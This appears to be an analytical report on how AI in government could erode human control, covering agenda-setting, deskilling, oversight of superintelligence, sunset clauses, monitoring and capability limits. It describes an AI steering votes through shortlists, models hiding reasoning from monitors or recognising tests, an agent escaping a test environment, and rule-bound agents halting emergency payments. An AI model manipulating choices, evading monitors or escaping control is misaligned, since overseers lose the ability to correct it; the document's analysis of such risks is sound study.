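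| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

Suppose an AI reviews three sites, A, B and C, and chooses two of them for five people to vote on. A would beat B by three votes to two, B would beat C by four to one, and C would beat A by three to two. The AI can therefore get any site it wants by choosing which pair to offer, although people cast every vote and nobody gives them false information.

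The council can even end up with a result that every councillor would reject. If all five would prefer a fourth site, D, to the other three, the AI can rule D out by leaving it off the list. The councillors could add D themselves only if they knew about it, which is why Boudreaux calls this form of control practically invisible.

If an auditor counts only the councillors, all 10 of the smallest winning groups are human. But a site has to get onto the shortlist before it can win, so an auditor could say that each decision needs the AI and three councillors. There are then still 10 smallest winning groups, but none is all human. The share of all-human groups is therefore 100% or zero for the same procedure, depending on where the auditor thinks the decision begins.

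Ministers have always depended on shortlists drawn up by human staff. To test whether an AI's shortlists are worse, a department can have staff compile their own for a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's, then compare the results. Boudreaux similarly writes down ideas before asking an AI model anything.

AI can also show politicians options they would otherwise never have seen. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online groups in 2024 to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Audrey Tang, a co-author of the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister when the groups met. The citizens gained influence over the law, but the software that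 combined their proposals also affected what parliament saw. Participants would need to check its summary against what they had said to know whether it was fair.

### Could people take a task back?

Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reclaim control once AI systems hold it. The systems would have to agree to give it up, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. Researchers can already test for the loss of skills, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine.

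Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients.

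*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this result as a signal that needs further testing. The result comes from a single study that compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI.

A newer trial didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

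| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from where they had started, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors ran from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

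Learning with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

These doctors used AI for months, whereas a government might rely on it for decades. Officials also need skills other than spotting a shape on a screen, such as knowing when a family's hardship justifies an exception. Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. If officials are similar,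 they might still remember how to process a claim after losing some of the judgment needed to decide it.

A department can also lose a skill by not replacing the people who leave, even if the remaining staff have forgotten nothing. Suppose it has 100 officers who can decide claims unaided, 10% of them leave each year, and it trains no new ones. After seven years it has 48, and after 15 years it has 21. If every officer, including the newly trained ones, then trained one newcomer a year, the department would have more than 100 again within three years, even with 10% still leaving. The department can therefore still take a task back while somebody can teach it, but this takes longer, and claimants would have to wait in the meantime.

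Governments have taken work back from private companies, but taking it back from an AI system is harder in one respect, because no experienced staff come with it. In 2021 the British government resumed direct control of the supervision of offenders in England and Wales, much of which it had outsourced in 2014. Around 7,000 of the companies' staff moved to the public service with the work.

People may also have too little reason to relearn a skill that AI has taken over. In an economic model from MIT, accurate AI advice discourages people from learning for themselves. Each person gains from the advice, but the community's general knowledge depends on people continuing to learn. Moderately accurate AI still leaves people better off on balance, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. The model also has a tipping point, a level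 of general knowledge below which the loss becomes lasting. The model by Athey and colleagues has no lasting loss of this kind.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions would have no incentive to rebuild lost expertise because AI would always look like the better investment. In simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people get better ways to contest decisions. These timelines depend on the simulations' assumptions rather than observations of any institution, so they are not forecasts.

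Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people. A benefits department could switch off its AI system in one office for a week each year, record how many claims the staff decide, and have experts check a sample for mistakes. If the staff decided fewer claims each year or made more mistakes, the department would know it was losing the ability to manage without the system.

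### Objections and replies

One objection is that governments never served ordinary people very well, so people have less influence to lose than the argument assumes. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups, they found that average citizens had little influence of their own. But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the questions. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time.

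Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions are already unequal, and argue that AI can make them more unequal. People with little influence over policy may depend more than others on their work being needed, since a strike can succeed where a letter to a legislator fails.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They don't serve in the army and few of them work, yet many governments spend more on them than on any other age group. They also vote in large numbers, which suggests that votes can protect people whom the state doesn't need. Supporters of the argument could reply that an election result takes effect only because officials, police and soldiers act on it, and some of them would refuse orders to ignore it. Pensioners would then be protected because the state needs those other people. No country has yet held elections without relying on such people, so nobody knows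 whether votes alone would protect anyone.

Courts and voters can also reverse a decision to use AI. Judges, or ministers under public pressure, ended the home-care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho, Robodebt and the British grading algorithm. These cases are good evidence that people still have control. But each involved a single system, the harm was visible, and people could take over the work, as in Britain, where teachers had already assessed their pupils. A government that had automated hundreds of services would find it harder to replace all those systems, and people may never notice the harm if an AI leaves good options off a list. The United Arab Emirates, which has the most ambitious plan for AI agents, has no national election in which voters could remove the cabinet.

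Others object that organisations adopt technology slowly enough for society to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, and institutions developed new rules for the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years instead of decades to adjust, and that AI could weaken them. The claim about speed is easier to test than the claim about weakened institutions. Researchers can count how many services a government automates each year, but when a regulator fails to act, it is hard to tell whether it has lost the ability or never wanted to.

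A government that adopts AI slowly can also lose control gradually. A department could take 20 years to automate its work and still end up with no staff who can do it themselves. The extra time helps only if departments use it to train staff and to test how well they can still work without the system.

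## How can people hold a more capable system to account?

A department that keeps its own experts can compare a system's work with theirs. Rost considers what would happen if no human expert were good enough to make the comparison. Theories of government have rarely addressed this case, because rulers and ruled have always had roughly comparable minds.

Rost's hypothetical superintelligence is far more capable than any person or institution in most matters of government. It has binding powers in one area, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. The constitution limits those powers, and people can suspend the system, replace it or let its mandate lapse. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures in the analysis don't depend on it rebelling.

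### Six tests

Rost draws six tests from political philosophy, AI safety research and the study of institutions, and applies each first to an existing institution and then to the superintelligence.

| Test | Question | Existing institution | Kind of failure with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in American sentencing | Theoretical |
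| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, question it and impose consequences? | Central banks | Technical |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Technical |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions effectively? | The European Commission | Theoretical |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | The EU's procedure for objections by national parliaments | Institutional |
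| Resilience | Can the rest of government keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Institutional |

Better engineering might fix the technical failures, for example with tools that show how a system reached a decision. Engineering wouldn't fix the institutional failures, but better-designed institutions might, such as a court that enforces the limits of the system's mandate. The theoretical failures need new political philosophy, because existing theories don't explain how anyone could justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasoning, or how people could effectively contest the decisions of a system that outperforms them at everything.

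Whether a failure counts as one of legitimacy or a technical one depends on why people can't follow the system's reasoning. People could have understood the formula behind the COMPAS risk score, but its maker kept it secret. Rost expects that people couldn't understand a superintelligence even with full access to it, because its advantage would come from reasoning they can't do. If better tools made that reasoning understandable, the legitimacy failure would become a technical one.

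### Why central banks remain answerable

Politicians facing an election are tempted to stimulate the economy even if this causes inflation later. Many countries therefore leave interest rates to a central bank, whose experts know more about monetary policy than most legislators do. The bank publishes the minutes of its meetings, its governor testifies to the legislature, and politicians choose the governor's successor. The political scientist Mark Bovens divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions, and these arrangements provide all three.

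Legislators can use these powers without being able to set interest rates themselves. With help from staff economists, they can see whether inflation is near its target and whether the governor's explanation makes sense. If the minutes are vague, legislators can question the governor, and if the answers are poor, they can press for a replacement.

With a superintelligence, legislators might receive complete minutes that they couldn't follow and testimony that they couldn't assess. They wouldn't know when to impose a sanction, and the system might evade one if they did. All three parts of accountability would fail together because they all depend on legislators' ability to judge the system's performance. Rost argues that legitimacy and non-domination depend on this ability too.

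Extra checks add little when they all depend on the same analysis, as with officers who all rely on one system. If minutes, hearings and appointments each independently caught half of all bad decisions, one in eight would get past all three, but half would get past if the three checks relied on the same analysis and so missed the same ones.

Judging the system only by its results wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone has to choose how to measure them. For example, a benefits system judged by how few of its refusals are overturned on appeal could score well by sending letters that discourage appeals. Overseers would need to notice that the measure no longer reflected what they cared about. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, only the system itself might be able to detect this.

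### Is the result built into the tests?

One objection is that Rost defines the system as beyond human understanding and then says it fails the tests because people can't understand it. Those tests come from democratic theories that already require rulers to be understandable and open to challenge.

Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions: central banks largely pass the accountability test, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails the legitimacy test. Tests rigged to reject everything would have failed both. But this shows only that the tests can distinguish between human institutions. A test can do that well and still be certain to reject an imaginary system whose definition contradicts one of the test's requirements.

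Rost's other reply is better. In it, Rost accepts that the tests reflect democratic commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the system or the theory is at fault. Someone who cares only about good outcomes can reject the legitimacy test, but would still need an independent way to tell whether the outcomes were good. Sorting the failures this way also adds to the definition, because it separates problems that engineers or lawmakers could work on from those that nobody yet knows how to approach.

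### From a superintelligence to one field

Much less of Rost's argument applies to a system that outperforms people in only one field. Forecasters can judge a hurricane model without relying on it, because they can see where the storm went and compare the model with others. They can also go back to an older model.

But the checks can also fail together if the overseers become less competent, even when the system isn't superintelligent. Suppose a benefits department buys a system to decide claims and then lets its experienced officers go. The remaining managers don't know whether the system's explanations make sense, what to ask the supplier or when to cancel the contract.

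General-purpose models fall in between. Rost notes that people can inspect what a language model writes but can't fully trace how it produced the answer. If a legislature's staff used one model to analyse interest rates, flood defences and benefit fraud, a flaw in it could weaken their oversight of all three.

### Checking can be easier than doing

The main counter-argument is that people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can check a completed grid in a minute. If the same is true of a decision in government, overseers can hold a far more capable system to account.

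The best recent example comes from mathematics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reports in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of choices involved. The problem is to find yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. With 50 choices there are about a quadrillion combinations, but anyone can check a proposed combination by reading down the list.

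The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before, so mathematicians could trust the result before they understood it. They still had to check that Lean had verified the statement they cared about, but that statement is much shorter than the proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could also learn from the AI's work and improve on it.

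The theorem slightly weakens the counter-argument, because finding an answer to 3-SAT is easier, relative to checking one, than many computer scientists had assumed. No one yet knows whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, a question known as P versus NP.

A government could use machine-checked proofs for some of its own work, such as to show that a pension program follows a formal version of the statute in every possible case. A lawyer would still have to check that the formal version matched the statute, and the proof would not show whether the statute was fair.

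Forecasts take longer to check, and a single one proves little. Suppose a system gives each of ten events a 20% chance. About two should happen if its forecasts are sound, and about three if the true chance is 30%, so ten events are too few to reveal the error. With 100 independent events, the expected totals are 20 and 30, a difference that chance would seldom hide. A ministry could collect that many results within months if it asked enough questions, and its staff could check them without knowing how the system made its forecasts.

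Policies with distant effects are much harder to judge by their results. Suppose a system recommends raising the pension age now to keep the pension fund solvent in 2060. By the time the result is known, the officials who approved the change will have retired, and nobody will be able to observe what would have happened if they had refused. Other countries' experience helps, but those countries differ in many other ways. Governments can randomly assign people to a training scheme, but they can hardly assign them different pension ages for 30 years.

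Officials can make long-term advice easier to check by asking for short-term predictions that follow from it. If a pension recommendation assumes that most 66-year-olds can find work, the system should be able to predict how many will have jobs next year. A wrong prediction is a reason to doubt the advice, though a correct one supports it less strongly, because the system may predict next year well and still be wrong about 2060.

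Overseers can also test a system before they give it any authority. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, and that models increasingly recognise tests. In one of the company's studies, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, not less often as one might fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but they gave an unreliable estimate of how often a model would misbehave.

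Rost similarly suggests that a superintelligence should have authority only where people can judge it by its results. That standard would allow it authority over flood forecasting but not over pension policy for 2060. The rule would deny AI authority in some of the fields where governments most need help, although officials could still treat its output as advice.

### Minimum human participation

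Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. For example, a rule might require at least one person in every group that can settle a decision, which they call a decisive coalition. This mainly addresses non-domination, because it prevents AI systems from deciding without any human agreement.

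On a committee of three people and four AI systems, the AIs can outvote the people. If the committee requires five votes instead of four, every winning group must include at least one person, and the three people together can block any decision. They still need two of the AIs to pass anything, so the rule protects them against unwanted decisions but doesn't restore their power to make their own. It also lets any three members, whether people or AIs, cause a deadlock.

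The rule also fails if the person in the coalition approves whatever the system proposes. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* therefore proposes amending American administrative law so that an identifiable person reviews every life-altering AI decision and records the reasons for approving or rejecting it. At ten minutes each, a million reviews would occupy about 100 full-time officers for a year. Some officers might let a language model write the reasons, which would defeat the purpose of the review.

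The think tank's other, cheaper proposal is for federal agencies to publish a list of the AI systems they use in decisions, with each system's criteria, known limitations and route of appeal. This would make agencies more transparent and answerable without a review of every case. It relies on claimants and their lawyers to find mistakes, so it works better for decisions people notice, such as a refused payment, than for those they may not, such as a decision not to send a police patrol.

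### Mandates that expire

A system that performs well tends to get more work. Rost describes several ways its mandate can grow. A legislature may give it a second field because it did well in the first. In a crisis, the system may exceed its powers and get approval afterwards because it helped. The boundaries of its mandate may also be vague, as when a system that manages floods starts to influence housing policy because houses stand on flood plains. Each extension may have democratic approval, but together they could amount to the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

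Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority ends on a set date unless a legislature renews it. The Romans set a similar limit when they appointed a dictator in an emergency, giving him sweeping powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, whom they appointed in 458 BC, resolved the crisis in 16 days and resigned. But the limit depended on other people's power to enforce it, and in 82 BC Sulla took Rome by force and became dictator with no time limit.

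A legislature can also renew powers out of habit. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. If an AI system's authority were subject to a sunset clause, legislators would face extra pressure to renew it when nobody else could do the work. They would have a real choice only if the department first had to show that its staff could take over.

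Short mandates for AI systems can cause some disruption. Legislators need time to review each system, and a missed deadline could leave claimants unpaid. Short mandates also discourage suppliers from investing in a system they may lose. A government could reduce these problems by reviewing high-stakes systems often and routine ones rarely.

Between renewals, someone also has to enforce the limits on an AI system. Rost describes an EU procedure that lets national parliaments object to a draft law on the grounds that its subject should be left to individual countries. If enough parliaments object, the European Commission must reconsider the draft, but it may go ahead anyway. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a draft law on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it but said the reason was a lack of political support, so the case is weak evidence that the procedure works. Rost suggests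 that an independent body with binding powers should enforce an AI system's limits instead.

### Dividing power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues base their wider plan on the American constitution, which divides power so that each holder can check the others. Local communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its effects. An independent body could demand documents and punish violations, and the law could keep AI out of criminal sentencing and asylum decisions. Governments would also run some AI of their own so that they didn't depend entirely on companies.

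The plan mainly addresses resilience, since a government with several sources of AI can survive the failure of one. Its designers treat AI as a fourth actor in society, but someone who considers AI a tool could adopt nearly all of the plan, because bans, demands for documents and local vetoes take effect through the people who build and use a system.

A local veto can protect residents from a bad system, such as a fraud detector that produces false accusations, but it can also keep out a good one. A town that refuses to join a good flood-warning network may endanger towns downstream. An oversight body may obtain every document it asks for and still lack staff who can interpret them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They therefore want central bodies to be small and powerful, but this makes it more important who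 controls those bodies.

Schneier and Sanders offer a simpler rule, that governments should use AI to spread power instead of concentrating it. They are comfortable with judges each choosing their own model but worry about one large company's product becoming standard throughout the courts. By the end of 2024, 20% of state legislative staff in the United States reported using AI, and another 40% were considering it. Legislators lose influence if staff use AI to write down what party leaders want, but gain some if they use it themselves to draft bills without a lobbyist's help.

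Spreading power in this way makes decisions less consistent, because two judges with different models may read the same statute differently. The rule could also fail even if everyone follows it. If one model is clearly the best, a thousand judges may each choose it, giving its maker as much influence as if the government had imposed it. Courts could require several suppliers, but some judges would then have to use a worse model.

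### Systems that check other systems

Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives could check one another. A government would then not depend on a single system, and the systems could keep up with the speed and volume of each other's work, which people can't match.

Suppose one system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 of them wrong. A second system that catches 90% of these errors leaves 20. But if both systems were trained on the same data and the checker therefore can't detect half of the errors, it catches 90% of the other 100 and leaves 110. Buying the checker from a different supplier may help, though systems from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes.

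A checker also gives officials fewer cases to examine. If the independent checker flags 180 errors and wrongly flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 correct decisions, officials have 670 claims to examine instead of 10,000. They still need enough skill to decide which system is right. With a superintelligence they might lack that skill, and they would then have to trust the checker for the same reason they had to trust the original system.

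The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems more capable than badly behaved ones. The blogger thezvi objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan would require limiting how fast AI advances, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). A monitor that reads the written reasoning would then miss more. Kaplan still thinks separate monitoring models can help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if developers make the monitors more capable too.

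### Training models to accept control

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules.

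Rost sees three ways a superintelligence could be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction: it might value being corrected, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might not be capable enough to resist. The last contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Rost leaves open whether a system might also reason its way to deciding that keeping people's trust was worth the limits. Microsoft's code describes a model that values being corrected, but the company still has to train one. It had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether models would follow the code under pressure.

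Such a code would leave some useful work undone. An agent that handles emergency payments, for example, might stop because of a rule that nobody had expected to apply. Families would then wait until an official intervened, because the agent never decides for itself which rules matter.

The code would also give more power to whoever is authorised to control the model. That is better than a system that nobody controls, but a leader planning to abuse power would want this kind of obedience. A model that accepts shutdown is safe only if the person who can shut it down notices in time that something is wrong, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

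### Limiting the gap itself

Most of these proposals try to manage a gap in ability between people and AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, instead call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is the only proposal here that deals directly with Rost's theoretical failures, because people need a new theory of how to be governed by AI only if they can't understand it.

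The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's reason for not relying on well-behaved AI alone: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

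OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives a probability of one quarter to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

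OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in November that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table shows Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as reported by IT之家, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general index of ability.

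| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI's Pachocki accepts part of Anthropic's criticism. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), he concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

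Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

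In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models' overall ability (margin of error 35% to 75%). A cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most, so a year's progress would take nearly two years. Ivanov doubts whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap pushed those companies to find other ways to improve them.

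Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Under the proposal, companies would also host outside auditors and wait before using a new model to develop its successor. These measures are harder to game than a single number, but the auditors would need enough skill to judge the company's work and enough independence to report what they found. A company that waited would also lose part of its lead unless its rivals waited too.

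Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. Shared limits are meant to protect careful companies from this disadvantage, but a company that ignored a limit while its rivals obeyed it would gain the most. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

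Even a well-enforced limit on general ability would still allow AI that outperforms people in narrow fields. DeepMind's hurricane model predicts storms, not text, so a limit on perplexity wouldn't apply to it. Language models that match professional forecasters already exist, and a limit on future models wouldn't remove them. Agencies that use these systems would still need staff who can check the results, whatever limits AI companies agree to.
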